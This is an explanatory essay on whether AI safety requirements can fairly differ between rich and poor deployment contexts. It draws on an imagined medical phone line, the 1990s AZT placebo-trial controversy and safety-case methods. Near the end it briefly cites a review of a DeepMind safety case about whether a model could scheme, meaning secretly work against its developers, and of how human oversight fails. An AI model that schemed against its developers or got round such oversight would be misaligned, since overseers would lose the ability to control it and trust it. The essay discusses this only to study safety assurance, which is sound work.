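# Whether AI safety requirements may justifiably differ across deployment contexts

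## What it means for a safety requirement to differ by context

A safety requirement for an AI system is something its developer or deployer must do or show before and during release, such as passing a test, having a doctor check the answers, or reporting accidents. Developers and regulators usually set different requirements for different countries, and within one country for hospitals and homes, or for adults and children. Most of this variation is harmless, and some is plainly sensible. But some could be a way of giving poor people a product that richer people would be entitled to refuse, and outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart.

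Suppose a company builds a language model for health advice and first sells it to clinics in a rich country. A patient describes her symptoms, the model drafts an answer, and a clinician reads the draft before the patient sees it. A regulator has approved this arrangement and can withdraw its approval, and a patient who is harmed can sue. The company then offers the same model by phone in a region where no clinician reads the drafts, no regulator has authority over the service, and injured patients have no realistic way to sue. The question is whether the company may hold itself to weaker safety requirements in the second setting than in the first.

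Real services come fairly close to the imagined phone line. PROMPTS, a text-message service in Kenya, began as appointment reminders that pregnant women started answering, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). It now receives about 15,000 questions a day. The software flags about 7% of messages as possibly urgent, or roughly 1,000 a day for a team of 18, and sends them straight to a nurse. The imagined phone line has no human in that role. Even so, one researcher whom NPR interviewed wanted to know whether, and how quickly, anyone would notice if the system mistook an urgent message for a routine one, an error that nobody would notice on the imagined phone line.

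### Thresholds, safety cases and protections

A *safety threshold* is the highest level of expected harm at which a release still counts as acceptable. A safety requirement is a measure taken to keep expected harm below that level. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) give an example threshold for catastrophes, under which the risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. For health advice, a count of serious injuries per million conversations would be more natural. Engineers do not treat these levels as fixed. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write technical standards, defines tolerable risk as risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society".

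A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated context. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and AI developers have recently adopted it. The company's safety case for the clinics does not carry over to the phone line because it assumes that a clinician is involved.

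That clinician belongs to the *external protections*: human oversight, regulation and legal recourse, which limit or remedy harm from outside the system. *Built-in safety* is the safety that the system's own design and training provide without these protections. ISO/IEC rank design above guards, and well above instructions to the user, as a way of reducing risk, because guards fail or people get round them, while a safe design usually stays safe. AI developers have often reversed this order. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) observes that partial automation of tasks such as diagnosis and driving has so far assumed human oversight as a central safeguard. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) similarly argues that AI safety proposals tend to take working courts, regulators and a free press for granted, and that a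 disclosure rule achieves little where nobody can act on what a company discloses.

A little arithmetic shows what the move from clinic to phone does. Write *e* for the share of conversations in which the model gives dangerous advice, *c* for the share of those errors that an outside check catches, and *s* for the average harm when one gets through. Expected harm per conversation is then

*e* × (1 − *c*) × *s*.

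Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000 conversations and clinicians catch 90% of these errors. Dangerous advice then reaches a patient in one conversation in 10,000. On the phone line *c* is zero, so the figure is one in 1,000. To keep harm at the clinics' level, the model would have to err one-tenth as often. It would probably have to do better still, since *s* also rises when the nearest hospital is half a day away. The calculation leaves out regulators and courts because they mostly act after the fact. A regulator stops a fault that would otherwise go on for months, and a court compensates the people already hurt by it.

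So the company can weaken its safety standard without changing the model. If it removes the clinician and adds no equally effective replacement, that is a *relaxation*, meaning a release under a weaker safety requirement than the same developer accepts elsewhere.

The size of the drop depends on how good the clinicians were at catching errors, which is open to doubt. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, and adds that the bias grows when a decision is urgent. If tired clinicians catch only half of the errors, moving to the phone only doubles the harm, but the clinics were also five times less safe than the company's safety case assumed.

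### Three things people call "different standards"

Safety requirements can differ between contexts in their means but aim for the same level of safety. In the clinics, a clinician reads every answer. On the phone line, the model gives only general information, and if callers describe symptoms, it passes them to a nurse, so that dangerous advice gets through no more often than before.

The same principle can give different results in different contexts. Suppose a company may release a model for answering medical calls only if its benefits outweigh its risks. Of every 1,000 callers, 20 have an emergency, and the model recognises 15 of these. The company may not release the model where it would replace a nurse line that recognises 19, but may release it where nobody currently answers the phone.

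A company applies different principles to different people if it releases a model at home only after a trial has shown that the benefits outweigh the risks, but releases abroad any model that local law does not forbid.

*Multinational Research* (Voo, Chin and Campbell, 2024) reports the bioethicist Ruth Macklin's view that procedures in medical research may differ between and within countries, but ethical standards that concern human rights and welfare should not. For example, researchers may use a less formal consent form or also ask a community leader's permission, but they must still get each participant's informed consent.

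Using different means can also require more of a developer in a poorer place. Orembo cites a United Nations scientific panel on machine translations that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". A developer whose users write in a language with little training data has to test for that kind of failure, while the English-speaking clinics would never need the test. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) defends fitting safety requirements to local risks for much the same reason, arguing that requirements work better when they address the threats that are common in a place.

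A company has a double standard in the full sense only when it applies different principles to different people. The old maxim of fairness is to treat like cases alike, which Macklin's *Double Standards in Medical Research in Developing Countries* uses as a section title. A company that uses different means can tell both groups that they are equally safe. A company that applies one principle can at least tell the callers in the second place that it would have decided the same way for its home customers in their position. The company that checks benefits at home and only legality abroad can say neither, because it would treat its home customers better even if they had the same illnesses and the same lack of nurses.

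A single principle that gives different results in different contexts can still hide a double standard, because the results depend on what someone chooses to weigh. If the company measures harm by the compensation it expects to pay, rather than by the damage to callers' lives, then injuries in a region without usable courts cost it almost nothing, and nearly any release will pass there.

The other input is what would happen without the release. Landes (2005), in *Can context justify an ethical double standard for clinical research*, calls the appeal to local scarcity an ethical loophole. The rule "give each participant the care that is usual where she lives" applies to everybody, but it entitles a rich patient to a proven drug and a poor one to nothing. *Setting a Minimum Standard of Care in Clinical Trials* calls this outcome a double standard. Landes adds that supporters of the disputed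 trials claimed that they did not need to supply the better treatment to participants, not that they were unable to.

In the example above, the lack of a nurse to answer the phone looked like a fact about the district. It may partly reflect the company's budget, given that PROMPTS pays for 18 nurses to serve an estimated 700,000 users a year. A useful check, though far from complete, is to ask whether the company found each difference between two places already there or could have removed it at a cost it accepts elsewhere.

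### Contexts within a single country

A system's *deployment context* consists of its users and the place, institutions and conditions in which they use it. Contexts can differ within a country as well as between countries.

Safety requirements can also differ by user group. Under American law, software that advises health professionals can fall outside the rules for medical devices if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. Software that advises patients or their caregivers counts as a device. Requirements can also depend on the time frame. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates, for a clinician, a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the agency does enforce them. Both rules are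 cases of different means. Where a competent person has time to check the software's output, that check provides some of the protection, and where nobody can, the regulator reviews the software. American rules for newer systems are still unsettled. The FDA (2026) has asked for public comment on medical devices built on generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the agency's framework as considering how independently a device acts and how much damage a wrong output would do.

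Developers vary their own safety requirements by sector. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendations in high-risk areas, including medicine, law, credit and housing, before they reach someone who might rely on them. This requirement covers interpreting a person's symptoms but not providing general health information. The policy also has extra rules for products that serve minors, lets vetted security and life-science professionals apply for adjusted safeguards, and allows the company to tailor restrictions for some government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. This last provision applies the same principle to different customers with different results, and outsiders largely have to trust the company's judgment.

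The setting matters even for ordinary products. ISO/IEC note that employers can often control risks through training, procedures and compulsory equipment, which households lack. They also identify vulnerable consumers, who may be at greater risk because of age, illness, poor literacy or lack of access to safety information. Many people in rich countries are vulnerable in these ways.

Context also includes how a model is released. Buhl and colleagues distinguish offering access to a model through the developer's own servers from publishing its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. While Anthropic runs a model itself, it can monitor use and suspend accounts. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can run a copy on their own machine, with no operator in control. A man in London who asks a downloaded model about his chest pain has access to hospitals, regulators and courts,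 but within that conversation only the model's built-in safety protects him, as with the caller on the phone line.

### Something rather than nothing, and what people are owed

Anthropic's rule on medical advice would forbid the imagined phone line, at least if the company built it on Anthropic's models and let it interpret symptoms. The rule makes no exception for places without clinicians. People may think this protects callers or leaves them without help, depending on which of two intuitions they start from.

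The first is that something is better than nothing. About 6,000 women in Kenya die each year from causes related to pregnancy or childbirth, according to figures cited by NPR, and delays in seeking care are thought to play a part in almost a third of those deaths. A woman who starts to bleed at night, far from a hospital and with no internet, can send a text. The need extends beyond remote villages. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026), a report on a locally made AI midwife app, begins with a first-time mother in a suburb of the capital who could not ask the midwives all her questions. It seems perverse, and rather easy for someone who already has a doctor, to withhold a helpful service from these women because it falls short of a standard that nobody else is offering to meet.

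The second intuition is that poverty must not lower what people are owed. Landes objects that arguments from local scarcity make what a person is owed depend on her income and her country's health budget, neither of which she chose, and so "take advantage of her circumstance and poverty". On this view, the callers' lack of alternatives is a reason for the company to take more care, since they have nobody else to catch its mistakes and cannot easily leave.

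The two agree more often than their defenders suggest. Both favour a phone line with nurses over one without. They differ when the company says it will release either the weaker version or nothing, and much then depends on whether that is true.

The closest precedent is a dispute over medical trials in the 1990s that gave some pregnant women with HIV in poorer countries a placebo when doctors in the United States already had a proven drug regimen. There too, a well-funded outsider offered people less than it would have owed patients at home. Its defenders argued that those people would otherwise have had little, and its critics answered that this lack of alternatives made the offer suspect.

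## The dispute over placebo trials of AZT in poorer countries

A woman with HIV can pass the virus to her child during pregnancy, at birth or through breast milk. In 1994 American and French researchers reported that the antiretroviral drug AZT (zidovudine) could prevent about two-thirds of these infections among women who did not breastfeed. Their trial, ACTG 076, enrolled 477 pregnant women and randomly assigned each to AZT or a placebo. *Reduction of maternal-infant transmission of human immunodeficiency virus type 1* (1994) estimated that 25.5% of infants in the placebo group became infected, compared with 8.3% in the AZT group. The researchers stopped the trial at the first planned review of the results and offered AZT to all the women still taking part. American health officials soon recommended the regimen for most pregnant women with HIV.

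Few poorer countries could use this AZT treatment. A woman had to take the drug five times a day for much of her pregnancy and receive it by drip throughout labour, and her baby then needed a dose every six hours for six weeks. The drugs cost about $800. Cox adds in *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics* that many women in these countries first saw a health worker late in pregnancy, and that delivery rooms often had no means of giving a drip. Most mothers in the worst-affected African countries also breastfed, which kept exposing their babies to the virus after treatment ended.

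So researchers looked for a shorter, cheaper treatment. In June 1994 officials from the World Health Organization, the United Nations and two American agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), met in Geneva to plan trials for poorer countries. They decided to compare short courses of AZT with a placebo. Other groups planned trials of cheap measures such as vitamin A and vaginal washing.

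In September 1997 Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe, of the American consumer group Public Citizen, attacked these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They counted 18 trials with more than 17,000 women. In 15 of the 16 trials in developing countries, some or all of the women received no antiretroviral drug, while every woman in the two American trials received one.

### The case against the placebo groups

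In an editorial in the same issue, *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*, Angell (1997) based her objection on equipoise. Investigators are in equipoise when they have no good reason to think one of the treatments they are comparing is better than another. Without it, they knowingly give some participants the worse treatment. Angell argued that the need for equipoise rules out a placebo wherever an effective treatment exists, and ACTG 076 had shown that AZT was effective.

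The defenders could answer that they were in equipoise about a different comparison, since nobody had shown that a *short* course of AZT worked. The Institute of Medicine later accepted this reasoning in its *Review of the HIVNET 012 Perinatal HIV Prevention Study* (2005), which judged the original placebo group in one of the disputed trials ethically justified. Lurie and Wolfe thought the doubt was exaggerated. Their *Letter in Medical Journal of Australia on Perinatal HIV Transmission Prevention Trials* (1999) cites data from 1993 showing that most transmission happens in the last weeks of pregnancy and during delivery, the period that a short course covers. It adds that in ACTG 076, women who took AZT for about 7 weeks seemed to benefit as much as those who took it for about 17.

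In her most disputed passage, Angell compared the justifications for the trials with those for the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service followed 412 poor African-American men with untreated syphilis from 1932 to 1972, long after penicillin had become widely available. Defenders of Tuskegee had argued that the men would probably have gone untreated anyway, and that the results would be especially valuable for people like them. Angell thought defenders of the AZT trials were making the same two arguments.

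Two AIDS specialists, David Ho and Catherine Wilfert, resigned from the journal's editorial board over the controversy. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist who himself opposed the placebo design, thought the comparison with Tuskegee unfair because the researchers there had told the men that they were getting treatment. The AZT researchers asked for consent, although critics questioned how well the women understood what they were agreeing to. The comparison does point to a weakness in the defence, which relied on a factual claim about what the women would otherwise receive. That claim was doubtful in Thailand. *Ethical issues in clinical trials in developing countries* (Brody, 2002) mentions a debate about donated resources that became available there between the planning and start of the CDC's trial.

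Angell thought a placebo could sometimes be defended in a poor country. The same issue included a placebo-controlled trial of tuberculosis prevention in Ugandan adults with HIV. She wrote that its ethics depended on the strength of the earlier evidence, and since experts disagreed about that evidence, she thought a case could be made for the placebo. She rejected the argument that the placebo was justified because Ugandans usually got no preventive treatment. Her principle allows a placebo only when there is real doubt about the treatment, however poor the country is.

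Public Citizen's *Letter Concerning Funding of Unethical Trials Which Administer Placebos*, sent to the US health secretary, estimated that the trials would lead to 1,504 preventable infant infections, all of which it treated as deaths. It counted 10,028 women who would get either a placebo or an unproven measure and multiplied that number by 15%, the difference between the infant infection rates without AZT (22.6%) and with it (7.6%) in updated ACTG 076 figures. Counting only the women on placebo gives 714 preventable infections.

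The estimate may be too low, because untreated transmission was higher than 22.6% in some poorer countries. It may also be too high, because the letter assumed that AZT would work as well for women who breastfed, and later results make that unlikely. The letter's argument about cost is stronger. A health ministry might be unable to buy the full regimen for a whole country, but a research sponsor could buy it for a few hundred participants, and the manufacturer had usually supplied AZT to such trials for free.

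### The alternative that the critics proposed

Lurie and Wolfe wanted the search for cheaper regimens to continue, but through *equivalence trials*, in which every woman receives AZT and researchers test whether a short course is nearly as good as a long one. They thought this was also the better question, since the answer would tell a country how much protection it gave up by choosing the cheaper course. They calculated that an equivalence trial would need 620 women and a placebo trial 500, a difference that a few more clinics could make up.

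Whether the two designs really need similar numbers depends on how much worse the short course may be and still pass. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is

*n* = *k* × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²,

where *n* is the number of women in each group, *p* is the transmission rate expected in both, *m* is the largest loss of protection that still counts as equivalent, and *k* is a constant that rises with the certainty the researchers want. If *p* is 10%, *m* is six percentage points and *k* is about 6.2, a common choice, each group needs about 310 women. That makes 620 in all, the same as Lurie and Wolfe's figure. With a margin of three points, the trial would need almost 2,500. So the critics' design was about as quick only if a country would accept a short course that might let nearly six more infants in every hundred become infected.

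### The scientific defence

Varmus and Satcher (1997), the directors of the two American agencies, replied in the same journal a few weeks later with *Ethical complexities of conducting research in developing countries*. They called the Tuskegee comparison unfair. They argued that nobody had proved the ACTG 076 regimen effective in developing countries, and that these countries could not afford it anyway. They said the main reason for using a placebo was that it gave definitive answers about safety and effectiveness where the study took place.

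Suppose that 15% of infants become infected after a short course and 8% after the long one. The short course has failed an equivalence test with a six-point margin. A health ministry that cannot afford the long course still has to decide whether to buy the short one, so it needs to know the infection rate without treatment. If that rate is 25%, the short course prevents ten infections in every hundred births, but if it is 16%, the short course prevents only one. Estimates of the untreated rate ranged from 13% to 48%, so a ministry could not just look it up. *Clinical trials in developing countries* (Studdert and Brennan, 1998) describes this as the difference between measuring an absolute benefit and a marginal one.

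This seems to be the best argument for the placebo groups, and it is stronger for very poor countries than for Thailand, where a long regimen was nearly feasible. The argument that placebo trials give faster answers is weaker. Lurie and Wolfe compared the two trials that had four treatment groups each. Harvard's equivalence trial in Thailand needed 1,554 women, while the United Nations trial with a placebo group aimed for 1,900. They also blamed the NIH, whose reviewers had insisted on a placebo, for delaying the Harvard trial by several years. Moreover, faster answers save lives only if someone acts on them, and South Africa's government had not paid for even a pilot AZT programme by 1999, although the country had supplied 52% of the participants in one successful placebo trial.

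The sponsors also relied on local support. According to an essay in Time, African scientists had chosen the design themselves. However, Public Citizen's *Crucial Data Ignored in Justifying Placebo Studies* quotes a 1995 CDC memo describing some Ivoirian physicians as uncomfortable with the design.

### What the placebo trials found

The first result came from two hospitals in Bangkok. Thai and American researchers gave 397 women either a placebo or AZT tablets, twice a day from the 36th week of pregnancy and every three hours during labour. The women agreed not to breastfeed. *Short-Course Zidovudine for Perinatal HIV-1 Transmission in Bangkok, Thailand* (1999) reports transmission rates of 18.9% with the placebo and 9.4% with AZT. The short course cost $50 to $80, less than a tenth as much as the full regimen but still about eight times what most developing countries spent per patient on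 health care each year.

Both sides said the result proved them right. The defenders had an affordable regimen less than two years after the trial enrolled its first woman. Cox, an activist who supported the placebo design, thought the regimen could save millions of lives. The critics had already said that a short course would probably work. With about 200 women on placebo, the difference in infections between the groups comes to roughly 19 infants, whom the critics thought the researchers could have protected. The CDC announced the result on 18 February 1998, and other research teams soon stopped giving placebos as well.

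One of these teams was running PETRA, the United Nations trial in South Africa, Uganda and Tanzania. It tested AZT with a second drug, lamivudine, in three courses of different lengths. The table gives the percentage of infants infected. Brody used the interim figures, and the later ones come from *Efficacy of three short-course regimens of zidovudine and lamivudine* (2002).

| When mothers and babies received the drugs | Interim figure | 6 weeks after birth | 18 months after birth |
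|---|---|---|---|
| From the 36th week of pregnancy, in labour and for a week after birth | 7.8% | 5.7% | 15% |
| In labour and for a week after birth | 10.8% | 8.9% | 18% |
| In labour only | 15.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| Placebo | 16.5% | 15.3% | 22% |

Giving the drugs only during labour did little or nothing. Brody points out that if PETRA had used the American placebo group from ACTG 076 instead of its own, its researchers would have compared transmission rates of 15.7% and 25.5% and declared the labour-only course a success. Health ministries might then have bought an ineffective treatment because untreated transmission happened to be lower at the African sites than in the American trial.

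Some critics had proposed using earlier groups of untreated women for comparison, and PETRA is good evidence against that. It is much weaker evidence against Lurie and Wolfe's proposal for equivalence trials. In such a trial, the labour-only course would probably have looked clearly worse than a long course of AZT, and nobody would have recommended it. The researchers would have missed only that it was no better than no treatment. PETRA does count against Lurie and Wolfe's confidence about short courses, since treatment at the time of delivery was not enough.

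About three-quarters of the mothers breastfed, and the last column shows that much of the early benefit had gone after 18 months. No choice of control group could have solved this problem. The best course lowered infections from 22% to 15%, a gain of 7 points compared with the 15 that Public Citizen had assumed, although it was also shorter than the course in ACTG 076.

HIVNET 012, a trial in Uganda, also began with placebo groups. The researchers dropped them after the Thai announcement, when only 19 women had received a placebo. They then compared a short course of AZT, given during labour and the baby's first week, with another drug, nevirapine, given as one dose to the mother and one to the baby. By six to eight weeks after birth, 11.9% of infants in the nevirapine group were infected, against 21.3% in the AZT group.

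HIVNET 012 could do without a placebo because nevirapine worked better than the short course of AZT. If a new drug beats an older one that is at worst useless, it must be better than nothing. If the two had done equally well, the researchers could not have said whether both worked or neither did. Brody therefore expected later trials to use an active control, meaning a real treatment instead of a placebo, and to aim to show that one treatment was clearly better. HIVNET 012 did not give its control group the best proven treatment either, since its AZT course was much shorter than the one in ACTG 076.

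### The equivalence trial in Thailand

Harvard's trial went ahead without a placebo. Studdert and Brennan explain that their university's committee, which had rejected a placebo, never had to decide whether Thai women were entitled to American treatment. An equivalence trial could answer the main question, and the committee had heard that a regimen like the one in ACTG 076 would soon be widely available in Thailand. They suggest that other committees follow the same order, asking first whether good evidence supports the existing treatment, then whether that evidence holds in the new place, and then whether another design would work. A committee would have to settle what poorer participants are owed only if no other design would work. Studdert and Brennan decline to guess what their own committee would have decided in that case.

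*A Trial of Shortened Zidovudine Regimens to Prevent Mother-to-Child Transmission* (Lallemant, Jourdain and colleagues, 2000) reports the outcome of a trial that enrolled 1,437 women at 27 Thai hospitals, many of them rural. Mothers began AZT in either the 28th or the 35th week of pregnancy, and babies took it for either six weeks or three days, which made four combinations. The longest regimen resembled ACTG 076 but used tablets instead of a drip, and cost $174. The researchers set the margin at six percentage points because they judged that beyond this, the savings and convenience of a shorter course would no longer make up for the extra infections.

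At the first interim analysis, 10.5% of infants on the shortest course were infected, compared with 4.1% on the longest. The researchers stopped the shortest course and gave the full six weeks of treatment to babies whose mothers were still on it. By the end of the trial, the rates were 6.5% for the longest course, 4.7% when only the baby's treatment was short, and 8.6% when only the mother's was. Both shortened courses met the test of equivalence, though the one that shortened the mother's treatment did so narrowly. Lallemant and colleagues recommended starting the mother early and treating the baby for three days.

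The result supports the critics on the main practical question. Ordinary hospitals in a developing country ran a trial in which every woman received AZT, and they found a cheaper regimen that protected infants about as well as the long one. Lallemant's shortest course, which was close to the one the Bangkok trial had just made famous, resulted in more than twice as many infections as a $174 alternative. Because the Bangkok trial compared its course with placebo, it could show that the course was better than no treatment, but not whether another affordable course would work better.

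Defenders of the placebo trials can also find support in the trial by Lallemant and colleagues. The researchers had to compare their shortest course with placebo groups from earlier trials to show that it was better than no treatment, a kind of comparison that would have misled researchers in PETRA. All their participants agreed to use formula, so the trial provides little evidence about places where mothers breastfeed. An editorial that Hirozawa quotes also warned that starting treatment at 28 weeks requires earlier and more frequent antenatal care, and so a strong health system. A country without one might still have had to choose between the Bangkok course and no treatment.

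### From drug trials to AI releases

The company with the imagined phone line resembles the sponsors of the AZT trials in some ways. It has a safer version at home, says that version costs too much to offer abroad, and says that the callers would otherwise have nobody to ask. Lallemant's trial is a reason to ask whether the company has tried anything between the safer version and the one it offers abroad. Having nurses answer only the most worrying messages might cost far less than having a clinician read every draft, and the company could test that arrangement against the full one. Like Lallemant and colleagues, it would have to decide beforehand how much worse the cheaper version may be, for example how many more missed emergencies per 1,000 callers it would accept. PETRA is also a reason to be cautious about the claim that the phone line is better than nothing. The company needs to know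 how people in that region fare without it, and figures from another country may mislead.

A bad answer from a model can do harm that a placebo does not. Defenders of the trials could say that the trials took nothing away from anyone, because women on placebo got an inactive pill that left their babies at about the same risk as if there had been no trial. A company releasing an AI system cannot assume this, because a caller who is wrongly reassured by the model's answer may stay at home when she would otherwise have set out for a hospital.

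In other respects a release is easier to defend than the trials were. No callers are randomly assigned to get no help. Public Citizen's case also rested partly on the special responsibilities that researchers take on when they enrol people in a study. A company that offers a service to willing users has not enrolled them in one, so it may reasonably deny that it owes them the best care available anywhere in the world. But the main justification for the placebo groups was that they produced knowledge that would protect other children. An ordinary release has no control group, and a company can run its service for years without learning whether users are better off.

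AI companies also have different motives from the sponsors of the AZT trials. Governments and the United Nations paid for most of the trials and had nothing to sell to the women in them. A company usually earns, or hopes to earn, money from releasing a system, so it has a financial reason to conclude that the cheaper version is safe enough.

The trials also had more supervision than the phone line. Ethics committees in both the sponsoring and the host countries reviewed most of them, which Public Citizen took as proof that the committees were inadequate. Researchers had decided in advance when to examine the results and when to stop, and Lallemant's team used those rules to end the shortest course. For the phone line, no outsider has to approve the release, and nobody has agreed in advance what would end it.

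A release can also reach far more people than a trial. The 18 trials that Lurie and Wolfe counted involved about 17,000 women, whom staff tested, counselled and saw again after the birth. The Kenyan text-message service PROMPTS receives almost that many questions in a day. At the invented rate of one dangerous error per 1,000 conversations, a phone line that busy would give about 15 people dangerous advice every day, and without follow-up visits the company might never hear about most of these errors.

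## Finding which protections a safety case assumes and which are missing

Anyone judging a proposed release should start with the safety case for the setting where the system already runs. The company with the imagined phone line has one for its clinics. Much of it concerns the model and may also hold in the new setting. The rest concerns external protections, such as the clinician who reads the drafts. The reviewer should first list every claim about these protections and check whether each is true in the new setting.

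### How a safety case records its context

A safety case usually consists of claims, evidence and arguments, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a body of trusted facts such as test results, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the two. The safety case must also give its context, the conditions in which the argument applies. Buhl and colleagues call this the scope, which includes a description of the system, its users and its safeguards, and a list of assumptions. In their sketch of a safety case for a widely available model, one safeguard is an AI assistant that flags suspected misuse to a staff member.

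The central part of the clinics' safety case might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 500 of the answers that patients receive are dangerous. |
| Context | Adult patients write in English, and a clinician reads every draft before sending it. |
| Evidence | Testers found 100 dangerous drafts among 10,000. Clinicians who reviewed the drafts stopped 90 of those 100. |
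| Argument | One draft in 100 is dangerous and one dangerous draft in ten gets through, so 1 answer in 1,000 is dangerous. |

The safety case includes the clinician in its context, evidence and argument. Without her, the same tests support only the claim that 1 answer in 100 is dangerous.

Some safety cases never mention the institutions they rely on. Habli and colleagues give example safety requirements for a satellite service that detects wildfires. The service must identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument picks up, locate each to within 200 metres and inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire starting. It could meet all these requirements in a district with no fire brigade, where the alerts would protect nobody.

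### Four questions to ask

A reader can find most of the protections a safety case assumes by asking who checks the system's outputs, who monitors it for faults, who can withdraw it and who compensates people it harms. The table lists the answers for the imagined company.

| Question | In the clinics | On the phone line |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the answers? | A clinician reads every draft. | Nobody does. |
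| Who monitors for faults? | Clinic staff see many patients again and can report problems. | The company has its own records, but callers who come to harm may never ring back. |
| Who can withdraw the system? | The regulator can, and each clinic can stop using it. | Only the company can. |
| Who compensates injured people? | A court can order the company to pay. | The company pays only if it chooses to. |

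Each answer should name a person or body that has the power, the time and the information to do the job. A health ministry may have the legal power to stop a service but no way of learning that the service gives bad advice. The ministry then counts as a protection only if somebody tells it about the bad advice.

Written procedures are weak evidence that a check takes place. Habli and colleagues describe a study of intravenous drugs in intensive care. The rules required nurses to have a written prescription before giving a drug, but in emergencies, or when doctors were too busy to write one, nurses sometimes gave drugs on a spoken instruction. That may be good care, but a safety case that counted the written prescription as a check would overstate how often the check happened.

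Phrases such as "under human oversight" also need to be spelled out. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was not capable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. The reviewers objected that the case relied on human oversight without adequately specifying what that oversight consisted of in practice. Without that detail, nobody can check whether the same protection exists in another country.

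Evidence can also depend on a protection. Suppose the company points out that its clinics have had very few accidents. Clinicians there removed most of the dangerous drafts, so the record shows how safe the model and the clinicians are together. To judge the safety of the phone line, the company needs the error rate of the drafts before anyone corrected them.

The list can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues warn that many AI products depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. After such an update, the tests in the safety case describe a version users no longer get. Feakins and colleagues stress that in established safety engineering, a safety case lasts for the whole life of a system, from early development until its owner retires it. For the phone line, the company should answer the four questions again whenever the model or a protection changes,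 for instance if a partner hospital closes.

### How much a missing check matters

If one leaves out how severe each injury is, the formula for expected harm per conversation shortens to

uncaught harm = rate of dangerous errors × share not caught.

If the safety threshold is 1 in 500, the clinics meet it, since their rate of uncaught harm is 1 in 1,000. The phone line's rate is 1 in 100, which is five times the threshold.

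The highest error rate the model may have is the threshold divided by the share of errors not caught. The table uses a threshold of 1 in 500 throughout.

| Share of dangerous answers caught | Uncaught harm if 1 answer in 100 is dangerous | Highest error rate that meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 80% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 250 |
| None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |

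If the safety threshold stays fixed, a system with fewer external protections needs more built-in safety, so a poorer place may have reason to ask for a better model than a richer place needs.

The company must also test its model more to show that it is good enough. If testers find no dangerous answers among *n* independent and realistic test questions, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. At that confidence, they would need 150 answers with none dangerous to show that the rate is below 1 in 50, and 1,500 to show that it is below 1 in 500.

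But a safer model may not fully make up for the missing people. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case argue that product testing can never by itself justify releasing a system that could cause severe harm. They note that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices do not rely on testing alone. Tests can miss problems their designers didn't think of, and on the phone line nobody would be there to notice them. A company can instead replace a missing protection, for example by hiring nurses, and should then estimate how much the replacement catches.

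A safety case that gives only an error rate leaves out how long a fault would last, which depends partly on monitoring and the power to withdraw the system. Suppose the phone line gives 1,000 answers a day, two of them dangerous, and this meets the threshold. An update then raises the error rate to 1 in 100, which adds eight dangerous answers a day. If someone notices and stops the service after a week, callers will have received 56 extra dangerous answers. If it takes 60 days, they will have received 480.

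Compensation does not appear in either calculation, but the prospect of paying it gives the company a financial reason to prevent injuries.

### Reviewers may catch less than the safety case assumes

The clinics' safety case has less room for error than it seems to. If clinicians catch fewer than 80% of dangerous drafts, the clinics miss the threshold too. Clinicians may catch a smaller share in practice than they did in the tests, because one who knows she is in a test and has time to read is likely to do better than one at the end of a shift.

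The outside review of DeepMind's safety case lists automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure as predictable ways human oversight can fail. Alert fatigue means that people who get too many warnings stop responding to them. The reviewers add that an AI system may produce more output than people can realistically read, and that its errors are more correlated than those of human employees. If the model is wrong about a drug dose, it may give the same wrong dose in every clinic that uses it.

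An automated check can also look better than it is. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe their audit of a system that a Latin American government used to find children at risk. The developers reported a score of 0.94 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks cases. This means that 94% of the time, the model gives a higher risk to a random child whom the authorities later separated from their family than to a random child whom they did not. But at the risk level that triggered an alert, the system caught only 73% of the children who were later separated.

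If the company replaced its clinicians with software that caught 73% of dangerous answers, about 1 answer in 370 would still be dangerous, and the service would miss its threshold. Anyone judging a release should therefore ask what share the software catches at the setting the company will use.

### Where oversight is missing

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent survey of public protections. Researchers in 135 countries and territories looked for laws, policies and government action on AI between November 2023 and September 2025. Fewer than 30 countries had set up an independent body to oversee AI, and no more than 25 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. The most common form of action was training courses and workshops, which 70 countries had run.

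Rules on redress, which let people challenge an AI system's decisions or get a remedy for harm, existed in 43% of the countries. The figure was 78% in Europe, 33% in Africa and 21% in South and Central America. Many AI rules also have no legal force. Where developing countries had a policy on a topic in the index, it was non-binding in 78% of cases, compared with 42% in developed countries. Adams and colleagues found evidence of government action on these policies in 45% of cases in developing countries and 66% in developed ones.

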